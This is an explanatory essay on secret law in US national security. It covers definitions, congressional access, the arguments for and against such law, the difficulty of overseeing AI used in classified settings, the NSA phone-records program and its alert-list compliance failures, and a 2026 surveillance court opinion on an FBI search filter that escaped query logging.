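# Secret law and unpublished rules for military and intelligence AI

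## What secret law is, who can read it and the arguments about it

Secret law is binding legal authority, or a controlling interpretation of it, that a government classifies or otherwise keeps from the public. In the United States it takes the form of court opinions, legal memoranda, presidential orders, agency manuals and attachments to acts of Congress. Most of it concerns national security, including surveillance, detention, covert action and the use of force. Armies and intelligence agencies now use artificial intelligence in these fields, for example to search intercepted messages or suggest targets. The public cannot read many of the rules that govern this use.

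Deliberately keeping laws secret is a fairly recent practice in the United States. Goitein (2016) notes in *The New Era of Secret Law*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, that in 1789 the first Congress ordered every law to be printed in at least three newspapers. Around the War of 1812, however, Congress passed three statutes on the occupation of disputed territory in Florida and did not publish them until 1818. Goitein dates the systematic concealment of law to the years after the National Security Act of 1947, which reorganized the military and intelligence agencies, and finds that it intensified after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The phrase "secret law" came from the hearings on the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA), which gives the public a right to request government records.

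### Secret law and secret implementation

Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University, defined secret law in *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015) as "legal authorities that require compliance" but that the government classifies or otherwise withholds (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, FAS). A text can meet this definition without resembling a statute. In *Secret Law*, Manes (2018) counts any internal document, whatever its title, that sets general rules the officials concerned regard as binding, but not an order to carry out one particular action. Goitein uses nearly the same test, requiring that the text be binding and set a standard for future conduct.

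Both writers also call a law secret if the general public cannot read it, even when Congress and the courts can. Goitein's reason is that legislators have less incentive to work at oversight that voters cannot see, and judges who hear only the government's side are more likely to get the answer wrong.

The "torture memos" are a clear example of secret law. In 2002 lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, concluded that the laws against torture did not bind officials who interrogated suspected members of Al Qaeda or the Taliban. The torture statute was public, but only a small circle could read the interpretation that had displaced it until The Washington Post revealed one of the memos in June 2004.

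Secret implementation, by contrast, consists of undisclosed facts about how officials apply a public rule, such as the target, the informant or the method of interception. Manes illustrates the difference with ordinary policing, where few people object if a judge seals a search warrant to keep the suspect from hearing of it, but nearly everyone would object if judges sealed the constitutional doctrine on when the police may search.

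### The kinds of secret law and their readers

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) rules on government applications for intelligence surveillance, mostly after hearing only government lawyers. For its first two decades it dealt with individual cases. After 2001 its judges began to write long opinions that set the terms of entire programs. Some of these let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Agency lawyers read these opinions, and the government must send them to Congress. Since 2015 a statute has also required the government to publish the significant ones, though it may redact or summarize them. Even so, Goitein found that 25 to 30 older opinions or orders, issued from 2003 to 2013 and deemed significant by the Attorney General, were still classified in 2016.

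OLC opinions can have far fewer readers. Goitein reports that OLC, on White House instructions, kept the torture memos from the State Department, and that even the NSA's own lawyers could not read the opinion that justified the agency's warrantless surveillance. Using records that the Brennan Center obtained under FOIA, Goitein calculated that OLC issued at least 135 classified opinions between 1998 and 2013, about one in five of the total. There is no exact figure because OLC keeps no complete list of its most highly classified opinions. Hardly anyone except the president would have clearance to read such a list.

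Presidents also issue national security directives, under a title that changes with each administration. These have the same legal force as executive orders, but presidents publish executive orders and usually withhold directives. George H. W. Bush published none of his 79 at the time of issue, Bill Clinton 6 of 75, George W. Bush 29 of 81, and Barack Obama 9 of the 41 that Goitein could count by 2016. The agencies that must carry out a directive receive it, but Congress often does not. In 1992, congressional auditors found that none of the relevant committees regularly got copies.

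Even a published executive order can mislead, because its text can stay unchanged after a president stops following it. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse read out part of an OLC opinion according to which a president who departs from an executive order has not violated it, only "modified or waived it", and need not tell anyone.

Agencies below the White House write guidelines and manuals for their own staff. FOIA requires them to publish general rules in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, but exempts properly classified material, and the intelligence agencies have interpreted that exemption broadly. Between 1994 and 2016 the CIA published nine final rules there, none about its core work, and the NSA published two. Secret law also includes international agreements. Goitein found that 807 of the agreements the United States concluded from 2004 to 2014, or 42 percent,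 were secret.

Congress also makes secret law through classified annexes, which are secret attachments to committee reports on bills. A bill can give all or part of its annex the force of law. *Classified Legislation* (Rudesill, 2016) traces the practice to three annual national security acts. *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government* (Rudesill, 2016) found that, over 36 years, 68 statutes contained 124 provisions referring to 94 such documents, each kept in a safe inside a secure room. The two chambers generally do not vote on the annexes themselves.

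Rudesill distinguishes shallow from deep secrecy in Just Security's *It's Time to Come to Terms With Secret Law*. When Congress or the surveillance court makes secret law, the other branches receive it and the public learns that something exists, which he calls shallow secrecy. Deep secrecy is possible only in the executive branch, which can write a rule for itself, act on it and conceal that it exists.

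### How Congress gets access

Congress is the main reader of secret law outside the executive branch, but most of its members see very little of it. The House and Senate intelligence committees receive most of what the agencies hand over, including the legal basis for intelligence activities. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may limit notice to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

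Manes describes a system in which other members of Congress must ask to see the document, take the necessary oaths and read it in a secure facility. Representative Justin Amash said that the release he signed forbade him to discuss what he read even with colleagues who had clearance. Staff experts and lawyers often have no clearance for the material, so a member may have to interpret a dense legal opinion alone. A member cannot pass the material on without the executive's consent or a committee vote. Either full chamber can vote to publish classified information, but neither seems to have done so by the time Manes wrote.

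Even lawmakers with full access to secret law may lack a motive to challenge it. Jack Goldsmith, who ran OLC under George W. Bush, observed that the intelligence committees gain little from a secret fight with the executive branch, because no voter will thank them for winning and a terrorist attack would expose any limits they had imposed. Consistent with his account, the Senate committee held 165 closed hearings and 15 open ones from 2011 to 2014.

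### The case against secret law

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), made publication one of eight requirements that a legal system must meet. He knew that few citizens read statutes, but he thought laws should still be published so that the public can criticize them and so that officials who disregard them do not go unchecked. The point about officials matters most for military and intelligence rules, which seldom tell the public to do anything. Fuller allowed an exception for "grim necessity". His example, according to *The Many Faces of Secrecy*, was research into a new military weapon.

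Christopher Kutz, a law professor at Berkeley whom both Goitein and Manes quote, argued in "Secret Law and the Value of Publicity" (2009) that members of a society learn from its law what they collectively stand for. This gives a citizen reason to care whether she can read a rule that binds only interrogators, even if she will never meet one. If she cannot know whether her state permits torture, she cannot know whether she agrees with it, and to that extent secrecy cuts her off from membership. Secrecy also weakens the government's claim to rule, which rests on law. The argument is persuasive about torture or killing, but much less so about, say, the number of months an agency may store a record.

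Goitein's objections are more practical and easier to support with evidence. She argues that secrecy produces bad law and then preserves it. When Goldsmith took over OLC in 2003, he found the torture memos "sloppily reasoned" and withdrew two of them, a step almost without precedent. Weak interpretations normally meet resistance sooner, because about 670 federal trial judges and 13 appeals courts read one another's public rulings, and lawyers on both sides point out mistakes. Before 2015, the surveillance court heard almost exclusively from the government, and only the government could appeal a refusal. Congress has since created a panel of outside lawyers to argue other views, but the judges can choose not to call on them.

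Bad interpretations also last, because an opinion governs every later case of its type, whereas an operation may be over in days. A 2010 study by Trevor Morrison, a former OLC lawyer, found that OLC had later modified or withdrawn only 5.63 percent of its legal interpretations. That figure does not isolate the secret ones, but it gives little reason to expect the office to catch its own errors.

Manes also describes how secret rules affect the individuals they are applied to. In 2014 the government's terrorism database held more than a million people, of whom it had reportedly put about 680,000 on a watch list. Until a leak that July, the only rule it had disclosed was that officials needed "reasonable suspicion", and it would not say of what. People who believed they were on a list by mistake did not know the criteria, so they could not argue that officials had violated them or know what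 they would have to show to get off the list.

### The case for it

The strongest reason for secrecy is that a rule can reveal the activity it governs. A government that publishes detailed conditions for tapping a kind of cable reveals that it can tap such cables. Courts have accepted this argument. In 2008 a federal judge let the government withhold legal opinions about a surveillance program that had already ended, because the opinions would reveal intelligence-gathering methods. An appeals court has recognized that the mere existence of legal advice about a planned operation may show that the operation is likely.

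Publishing detailed rules also helps people evade them, which is why tax authorities do not publish how they choose whom to audit. This is a greater concern with software, because if a published rule set the score at which a program flags a phone as suspicious, the phone's owner could try to stay just below it. Manes replies that possible evasion is not enough to justify secrecy on its own, since police departments publish their policies on the use of force even though criminals can read them. He would ask whether disclosure would defeat a legitimate function or only make it somewhat harder. That is a fair test, but outsiders can rarely apply it because the evidence about harm is classified.

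Officials also need candid legal advice. If they expect it to be published, they may not ask for it, or may ask by telephone. The head of OLC said in 2015 that the office already gave the vast majority of its advice orally or by email, and some officials blame FOIA requests for a fall in the number of formal opinions. Goitein proposes denying legal force to unwritten advice. Manes points out that publishing a conclusion need not expose the argument that led to it, since drafts, rejected options and dissenting views can stay private.

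Secret law also has a historical defence, which its critics tend to pass over quickly. Rudesill notes that secret law in Congress and the courts began in the 1970s as a way to restrain the intelligence agencies after revelations of widespread abuse. On this view, a classified rule that somebody enforces is a real improvement on the absence of law it replaced, even if it compares poorly with a public rule.

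Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, builds on a similar comparison. Deeks (2020) argues in *Secret Reason-Giving* that officials decide better when they must justify their decisions in writing, even if no outsider will read the justification. They still write for the colleagues who will carry out the decision, future administrations, foreign allies, and an imagined public that would judge the reasoning if it came out. Deeks expects this to constrain officials as well. But she thinks public reasons are almost always preferable, and that secret ones are an improvement only over no reasons at all.

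The torture memos are a hard case for her. They gave reasons at length, in secret, and the reasons were terrible. Having to write the reasons down did not discipline the lawyers while the only readers were a few like-minded colleagues. Yet because the reasoning was on paper, Goldsmith could read it, see how weak it was and withdraw the memos. Secret reasons seem to help when they reach a reader who is independent enough to object and has the power to act. Without such a reader, they can do harm by giving officials legal cover.

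### Publishing the rule and hiding its application

Most of the dispute would end if a government could publish its rules and keep only their application secret. Manes thinks it often can, depending on how detailed the rules are. He argues that governments can usually publish rules on what an agency may collect, about whom, and what it may do with the information. Such rules are more specific than a statement that surveillance will respect the Constitution, which is safe to publish but almost uninformative. They are less specific than instructions for installing a particular device, which would reveal too much to an adversary.

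The record partly supports him. For years the government withheld its "minimization" rules, which set out how the NSA must treat Americans' communications it picks up while targeting foreigners. It released them with redactions after former NSA contractor Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, and they turned out to describe mostly the protections for Americans and contained little about what the agency could intercept. When leaks exposed George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping, his administration asked Congress to continue the program by public statute. Congress agreed, in what became Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Officials continued to praise the program's effectiveness after that. By July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies,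 had put all of its top-level directives online.

Two of these three examples come from programs that leaks had already exposed. They show that an agency can operate under public rules for an activity everyone knows about, but they are weaker evidence about an activity that no adversary suspects. Legal opinions on single operations are even harder to publish. In 2015 a judge accepted the CIA's claim that it could not separate the law in one memorandum from the secret facts around it. Goitein responds that lawyers mix the two because they never expect to publish. After 2013, some surveillance court judges began to write with release in mind, and the government could redact their opinions without making them unreadable. For the few opinions that can't be handled this way, she proposes releasing a vague summary immediately and the full text when the operation ends.

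So the separation works well for general rules and badly for numerical thresholds and one-off operations. The proposals for reform mostly follow that line. Rudesill sees three options, to end secret law, live with it or reform it, and offers principles for the last:

- Public statutes, as the public understands them, override any secret interpretation.
- No secret law may create a crime or widen the definition of one.
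- The government announces each new secret law, so that people can ask Congress to review it.
- Congress sees all of it.
- Each secret law expires, or becomes public, after a short period such as four years.

Goitein also wants a four-year limit, with at most two renewals, and a public index of everything withheld, but she would go further and forbid any secret interpretation that exempts the executive branch from a statute or stretches a statute's words beyond their ordinary meaning. Manes offers a way to rank particular cases. Secrecy is harder to justify the more a rule affects people outside government, the further it departs from what a reader of the public law would expect, the less detail the government discloses, the longer the secrecy lasts and the fewer officials know the rule. On nearly all of these counts, secret criteria for whom a drone may kill are harder to justify than a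 secret maintenance schedule for drones.

### What AI adds

Deeks's work on AI led her to study secret reason-giving. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, she realized she had to find out how often officials give reasons for classified decisions before she could ask how AI might complicate them. She later called this complication the "double black box". The inner box is an AI system that even its users cannot fully trace from input to output. The outer box is the classified setting in which they use it. Someone with clearance and a seat on the right committee can get through the outer box but still cannot fully trace how the system produces its output.

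Almost all the proposals from critics and defenders of secret law concern the texts of rules, such as publishing them, summarizing them, showing them to Congress or letting them expire. For an automated system, the text can show a reader what the rule permits. She must also find out what the system does, including how often it errs and on whom, and whether it stays within the rule when it is used.

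People made mistakes in carrying out rules long before AI. An FBI agent once misunderstood a routine form and put a Stanford graduate student on the No-Fly List by mistake. Even knowing the secret criteria perfectly would not have revealed the error, because it was in the paperwork. The government fought her lawsuit for years, and the mistake came to light only at trial, eight years after she sued. In that case, a court could at least question the person responsible about what he had meant to do.

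Software makes each step harder. If a rule requires a person to approve every target, a reader would need to know what the approving officer saw, how long she had, and how often she rejected a suggestion to tell whether the rule protects anyone. An engineer may also update the model, and the same rule then governs a system that behaves differently. A committee's staff lawyer can judge a legal opinion, but judging tests and system logs requires technical experts, and Congress already has trouble getting security clearances for its lawyers.

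Deeks's own remedy also works less well with AI, because it depends on the person who decides having reasons and being able to write them down. An analyst who follows a program's ranking may have nothing to record except that the program ranked this person highly. A later reader in Goldsmith's position would then have no argument to criticize.

For any secret or unpublished rule, it helps to ask who could read it and whether those readers could also see the system it governed. Who could contest the rule, and before whom? When practice departed from the rule, did an official, a judge, a committee, a journalist or a leaker find the error, and what did the government then correct?

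## The NSA phone records program, 2006–2015

In May 2006 the surveillance court began authorizing the NSA to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records were metadata, which included the two numbers on a call, its time, its duration and its route through the network, but not its contents or the subscribers' names. Even so, a single call to a hotline can reveal that the caller is a rape victim, an addict or suicidal, as the Second Circuit noted in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015).

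According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of cases at the University of Michigan, the program began on executive authority alone after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and received court approval only later. The government later denied collecting virtually every call record in the country, but it would not say which records it did not collect.

### How "relevant" came to mean everything

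The statute was public. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, as it stood in 2006, let the FBI ask the surveillance court to order a business to hand over "any tangible things". The FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that they were "relevant to an authorized investigation", such as one into international terrorism. An ordinary reader might have pictured agents requesting a suspect's hotel bill.

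In a classified memorandum, the government's lawyers proposed a much wider reading of "relevant." They argued that terrorists' calls were somewhere in the phone companies' records, but nobody could know where until the NSA had combined and searched them all. If the agency waited until it had identified a suspicious number, they said, most of that number's past contacts would be lost. They concluded that all of the records were relevant because the method worked only on the complete set.

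Judge Malcolm Howard accepted this on May 24, 2006. His order repeated the statute's test but did not fully explain why everybody's calls met it. The blog emptywheel, which studies surveillance documents, found no comprehensive reasoning in the order or in a supplemental opinion from December 2008. The controlling interpretation of a public law was secret for seven years, and apparently nobody on the court had written a full defence of it.

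The court required the NSA to keep the records on its own secure network, train the analysts who used them and report back to the court, which renewed its permission about every 90 days. The most important condition was that an analyst could search only from a number for which there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to one of the terrorist organizations named in the order. That meant the analyst needed specific facts that would make a sensible person suspicious. An American's political or religious speech was not enough on its own. But until 2014, NSA officials decided for themselves whether a number met the standard.

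An analyst could start from an approved number, called a seed, and find every number that had been in contact with it (the first "hop"), then the contacts of those numbers (the second), then their contacts (the third). If each phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, three hops would reach a million numbers. The suspicion test was therefore the main safeguard against using the archive for a general search of the population's calls.

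### How the alert list broke the rule

Before the first court order, the NSA had built an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. A computer compared the list with call records as they arrived each day. It notified the counterterrorism staff if, for example, a listed number had been in contact with a phone in the United States.

If a number had passed the suspicion test, the system could then automatically trace its contacts through the stored records. Otherwise, a supervisor had to decide that it met the standard before anyone could trace its contacts. NSA staff believed that this satisfied the court. But comparing a number with the incoming records was already a way of searching them, and the court had not allowed searches using unapproved numbers.

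The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) reports that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, about 11 percent, had passed the test as of January 15, 2009. The court later used the same figures. The NSA had been running numbers that had not passed the test against Americans' call records since May 2006.

The agency's explanation depended on the word "archived". The court had restricted access to "archived data", a term that at the NSA normally meant records in the databases analysts used, not records still on their way there. On May 25, 2006, one day after the first order, an agency lawyer approved procedures based on that meaning. She added a reminder that analysts must meet the suspicion standard before searching the archive. The court did not know that the agency read the restriction this way. The order already rested on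 a secret interpretation of the statute, and even fewer people knew how the agency interpreted the order.

The false reports began that August. A managing attorney at the NSA drafted the first account of the alert list for the court and wrote that every foreign number on it had met the suspicion standard. He asked colleagues to check that everything was "absolutely true", and nobody corrected it. The main reviewer on the operational side thought the description was legally right because no one could trace contacts in the archive from an unapproved number. Later reports repeated the claim in similar form until December 2008. They also gave the wrong size for the list. The last report's figure of 27,090 numbers came from the agency's separate record of approved numbers.

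At least nine NSA employees knew, or may have known, from May 2006 that unapproved numbers were being compared with the records. According to the agency's list, five of them, including two of its lawyers, received the reports. There is no evidence that any of them set out to deceive the court. Each seems to have understood part of the system and assumed that the report described it correctly.

The agency's internal checks did not help because they left out the automated comparison, which came before analysts traced contacts in the archive. Its inspector general examined the program's controls in September 2006, and later reviews covered whether analysts applied the suspicion standard properly when they traced those contacts.

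Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division found the error on January 9, 2009, when NSA staff briefed them on how the list worked. They emailed the agency that day to confirm what they had heard, and notified the court on January 15. The NSA then tried to repair the software, loaded the wrong list of numbers, and switched the process off on January 24.

### The judge's response

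Judge Reggie Walton wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of March 2 that the NSA's reading of "archived" "strains credulity". Because the agency decided when and where to store the records, that reading would let it avoid the suspicion test by searching them before archiving them. Walton also doubted that a misunderstood word was the real cause. The NSA had told him that the procedures resembled those it used for its other intelligence collection. If so, Walton reasoned, the agency had treated these records like any others, although the court had allowed it to have them only under special rules.

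By then the program had other problems besides the alert list. In April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records using 2,373 foreign numbers without the required finding of suspicion, and without knowing that they were searching these records. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. One analyst who had not installed the change made further improper searches. Two others searched using 280 unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009, apparently with the new version installed.

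On February 17 the government assured the court that it had taken significant steps to fix the problem. The next day the NSA discovered that a second automated tool had also been searching from unapproved numbers since 2006. The *Notification of Compliance Incident* (2009) explains that this tool usually ran automatically to support other programs. It gave analysts information about a number's calling activity but did not identify the phones at the other end of the calls.

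The NSA's director had conceded that "no single person" fully understood the system's technical architecture. Walton quoted this admission and went further, concluding that nobody inside or outside the agency could say with adequate certainty whether it was obeying the rules. The alert list was a fairly simple matching program, far easier to inspect than a modern AI model. The trouble arose because the people who understood the software, the people who understood the order and the people who wrote to the court each understood the process differently.

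Walton found that the court's misunderstanding went back to May 2006, when collection began, and that the inaccurate reports had prevented anyone from correcting daily violations for more than two years. He wrote that the safeguards as a whole had "never functioned effectively". He had asked in January whether he should hold anyone in contempt, but the March order punished nobody. The Department of Justice had replied that criminal contempt requires a willful violation and that NSA staff had followed their own lawyers' advice.

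The court sharply restricted the program. The NSA could keep collecting the records, but except for technical and compliance work, it now needed the court's permission for each number it searched. If someone's life was in danger, it could search first but had to tell the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. The government also had to finish a full review of the system, show that its technical repairs worked, and have the director of the FBI explain the program's value under oath.

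This last demand showed some scepticism. After nearly three years, the NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports naming 2,549 phone numbers, and it offered the court three examples of new preliminary investigations. Walton did not consider opening such an investigation particularly significant in itself, but he let collection continue because the government insisted the program was vital to national security.

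The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order BR 09-01* (2009) followed within days and kept the rule that the NSA had to request searches by motion. The court lifted the restrictions on September 3, 2009. The NSA also created a new post of director of compliance, according to a briefing paper for Congress reproduced by emptywheel. This was a fairly impressive response to a technical fault, because a judge eventually learned the facts, took away the agency's access and made the agency earn it back.

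### The legal reading meets an opponent

The 2009 dispute was about whether the NSA had kept to the conditions, but Walton also came close to the separate question of whether Section 215 allowed the collection at all. He observed that nearly all the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating, and that this alone would ordinarily justify refusing an application. He relied instead on the court's earlier rulings and on the safeguards, though he also described how badly the safeguards had failed.

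Few people could object to the orders. Section 215 let a company challenge an order it received, but none did in the program's first seven years under the court. The companies' customers could not object because they did not know about the orders.

That changed on June 5, 2013, when The Guardian published an order to Verizon that Edward Snowden had leaked. Six days later the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, sued. A plaintiff in federal court has to show a concrete injury, and earlier that year the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to other surveillance because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was watching them. But the ACLU could cite the leaked order, which required its phone company to hand over all its call records.

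The leak also led the surveillance court to defend the program in writing. On August 29, more than seven years after the first order, Judge Claire Eagan set out the reasoning in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion* (2013). She still heard only from the government. Its lawyers said at the hearing that they were preparing an updated legal analysis, but it was not ready.

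Eagan first considered whether the program was constitutional. The Supreme Court had held in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. She reasoned that if one caller has no such right, collecting the records of millions of callers does not create one.

On the statute, she adopted the government's 2006 argument from necessity. She noted that police seeking similar records for a criminal case must give a court "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are relevant and material. Congress had left those words out of Section 215, so she inferred that it wanted a lower standard for intelligence work. In her view, Congress made up for the lower standard with strict rules on what happened to the records after collection, and by letting companies challenge their orders.

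Eagan's final argument was that Congress had approved the interpretation by renewing Section 215 without change in 2011, after the government had prepared a classified report on the program for members to read. Courts normally presume that lawmakers who renew a statute accept judges' existing interpretation of it. Eagan thought it unnecessary to ask how many of the 535 members had read the report.

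The ACLU also lost at first. In December 2013 William Pauley, a district judge in New York, heard both sides and found the program lawful. Hearing both sides therefore did not guarantee a different result, but it gave the ACLU a ruling it could appeal. On May 7, 2015, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the program.

Judge Gerard Lynch's central point was that Section 215 required records to be relevant to "an authorized investigation". The government had never tied the records of everyone's calls to a particular investigation. Instead, it listed several terrorist groups and declared all the records relevant to the investigations of every group, which amounted to a single endless investigation of terrorism. The statute also excluded "threat assessments", the preliminary inquiries that FBI agents can open without specific facts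 about a suspect. Lynch reasoned that it made little sense for Congress to forbid the use of Section 215 at that early stage but allow the NSA to collect records before any inquiry had begun.

The government compared its orders to grand jury subpoenas, which can demand large quantities of documents. Lynch replied that even the broadest examples had limits. One covered certain money orders in Kansas City over about two years, and another covered a single doctor's files. The phone orders covered everyone and required new records every day with no foreseeable end. The government's reasoning would also have allowed it to stockpile the whole country's financial and medical records.

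He also rejected the claim that Congress had approved the program. In 2010 members could read the briefing paper only in a secure room for a limited time, and they could not bring staff or discuss the program with them. In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not pass the paper on to other representatives. Eagan relied on every member having had the opportunity to learn about the program. This seems to me the weakest part of her opinion, because presuming that lawmakers know the law is reasonable only when the law is public.

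Lynch suggested that his court may have disagreed with the surveillance court partly because it had heard from both sides. He left the constitutional question open and did not order the NSA to stop. Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, and the judges thought it prudent to let Congress debate the matter first, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *ACLU v. Clapper*.

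Government lawyers found the alert list problem after two years and eight months, without help from the public. They could do so because they had access to the people who ran the system and a rule to compare it with. The reading of "relevant" lasted nine years before a court rejected it, and nearly all the progress toward that ruling came in the two years after the leak. The Justice Department, which had found the alert list problem, had argued for this reading from the start, so its lawyers had no reason to look for a flaw in it.

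### Intelligence legalism and the three branches

Margo Schlanger, a former civil liberties officer at the Department of Homeland Security, attributes this pattern to what she calls "intelligence legalism". Her definition, quoted in the 2015 post *Beyond intelligence legalism* on the legal blog Balkinization, has three elements: rules with the status of law, limited enforcement by courts, and power for lawyers. Schlanger's *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State* traces the system to the 1970s, when it was meant to curb abuses by the intelligence agencies, and counts hundreds of people who work mostly or entirely on compliance and oversight.

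She complains that almost nobody has the job of asking whether the agency's rules are any good. These people's job is to make sure the agency follows the rules, and she does not claim that they are idle or insincere. She calls even perfect compliance "too paltry a goal" in an abstract that Schneier reproduces in *The NSA and "Intelligence Legalism"*. Peter Shane, a law professor, draws the same distinction in the title of his review of her article, *Getting from "May We?" to "Should We?" at the NSA* (2015).

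The 2009 affair fits her account well. Everyone involved asked whether the NSA had met the suspicion standard, and the fixes were better training, better software and a compliance director. The later litigation fits less well, because the Second Circuit decided that the program had no legal basis, not merely that it was unwise. A system full of lawyers ought to catch that kind of mistake. Legalism failed by its own standard because the lawyers who supported the program had no opponent for seven years.

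The government answered that all three branches had approved and overseen the program. The executive audited it internally, judges renewed it 41 times, and Congress received reports and extended the statute. The briefing paper for Congress also emphasized that the court, the committees and the executive had all responded actively to the violations. The 2009 order partly supports this defense, since it shows that oversight could be more than a formality.

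But the three approvals were not independent. The court relied on the NSA to describe its own system, and for more than two years the description was wrong. Eagan relied on the premise that Congress had accepted the court's interpretation, which many members had never seen. Members of Congress could in turn be reassured that judges had signed the orders. The forty-one renewals also count for less because each judge heard the same argument from the government alone.

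### What the USA FREEDOM Act changed

Publicity had begun to change the program before the appeals court ruled. In January 2014 President Obama cut the number of hops from three to two and arranged for a surveillance court judge, instead of an NSA official, to approve each seed. That month the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, concluded that the program was inconsistent with Section 215.

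Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2, 2015. It left the records with the phone companies and required the government to request them using a "specific selection term" such as a phone number. According to the ACLU, the surveillance court then let the NSA restart bulk collection for a 180-day transition, even though the Second Circuit had just found the program unlawful.

The act also addressed the one-sided hearings. The surveillance court must keep a list of at least five outside advocates with suitable expertise and access to classified information. When an application raises a new or significant question of law, the judge must appoint one of them or find that an appointment is not appropriate. This safeguard depends on the judge recognizing that the question is new or significant. An advocate in 2006 could have asked which investigation everyone's phone calls were relevant to,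 the question on which the program eventually failed.

The other reform was the duty to publish the court's significant opinions. The Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General review each one and decide how much of it the public can read. Some material is still secret, including a 2026 opinion on search filters. Outsiders have had little success in forcing disclosure. The *Appendix of Amicus Laura Donohue* (2018), a filing by one of the new outside advocates, lists a 2017 decision in which the surveillance court dismissed, for lack of jurisdiction, an ACLU request for the court's records on bulk collection. The case went through further proceedings in the surveillance courts, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2021.

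Both reforms apply only to questions that reach a judge. The NSA's interpretation of "archived data" did not reach one until Justice Department lawyers noticed at a briefing that the software did not match the reports. Before then, there was no opinion to declassify, and an outside advocate reading the file would have found only a statement that the numbers on the alert list had met the standard.

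## The undisclosed 2026 surveillance court opinion on search filters

On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court allowed one of the government's largest surveillance programs to run for another year, but criticized the software agencies use to search the data the program collects. Federal law gave the government 180 days to publish the opinion, but it had not done so by early December. Most of what outsiders know about the opinion comes from leaks, letters and complaints. As with the NSA's alert list, the dispute is about whether a computer process counts as a search.

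### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Section 702 lets the government require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence must first send the surveillance court a certification, which lasts up to a year. They must also submit procedures for choosing targets, limiting the use of Americans' information and searching the collected data. The judges approve these procedures but not the individual targets.

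*Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026), given to the Senate Judiciary Committee, puts the number of Section 702 targets in 2013 at 89,138. The official estimate for 2025 was 349,823, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net. In 2011, the last year with a public figure, the agencies collected more than 250 million internet transactions. Extrapolating from the growth in targets, Goitein thinks the annual total is now close to a billion.

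Many of these messages are to or from Americans. The government has refused to give lawmakers even a rough estimate of how many. The law forbids agencies to target a foreigner to reach a particular, known American, but it lets them search the messages afterwards. In such a query, an FBI agent might enter an American's email address and read whatever the database returns, without a warrant. The FBI has run improper queries on protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026).

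Congress responded in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA). It requires FBI staff to record their reason for each query about an American and to get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. The Justice Department must audit the queries. Most of these steps were FBI policy before RISAA made them law.

From 2018 to 2024, a statute required the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages in certain criminal investigations. Goitein testified that the FBI never complied, which gives some reason for caution.

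RISAA also requires the FBI's deputy director to approve "sensitive" queries, such as those about politicians or journalists. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, reported in a letter to colleagues that these queries more than tripled in 2025 and that the FBI would not explain why. Wyden (2026) added that the Justice Department's inspector general had found that the FBI did not track every request sent to the deputy director. The inspector general suggested a spreadsheet that would include the requests the deputy director denied. The FBI declined because this would "require additional resources". Without those records, it is hard to tell whether the approval step ever stops a query.

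### A search that nobody counted

All the duties in RISAA begin when someone runs a query. In August 2024, four months after the law passed, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a filtering tool that let staff search Section 702 data outside the new rules. The FBI had not counted these searches or recorded the reasons for them. No supervisor or lawyer had approved them, and the Justice Department had not audited them.

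Suppose an agent wants to read what an American wrote to a foreign target. She can type the American's address into a search box, and the system logs a query. She can also find the same messages by opening the target's messages and selecting the American's name from a list of the target's correspondents. If the programmers attached the approval form and the query counter only to the search box, selecting the name avoids both.

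This example is simplified, but it matches the legal issue. According to the Brennan Center, using the FBI's tool to search for Americans counted as a query, which the law required the FBI to record and approve like any other. No public source describes the tool as artificial intelligence, and it may have been ordinary database software.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), dated March 18, 2025, addressed the tool and approved the program for another year. The judge noted that the FBI's query procedures were identical to ones the court had already approved. Someone who read only those procedures would have seen no change, because the discrepancy was between the procedures and the software. The Justice Department told the court that it had shut the tool down in early 2025.

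The official statistics for 2024 are therefore incomplete, because they leave out every search made with the filter. The FBI reported 119,383 queries about Americans in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024, a fall of about 95 percent. Much of that fall may be real, but the Brennan Center considers the true number "likely unknowable" because the FBI kept no count of the filtered searches. The Justice Department's audits also missed these searches, so the improvement they found in the FBI's compliance applies only to the searches they covered.

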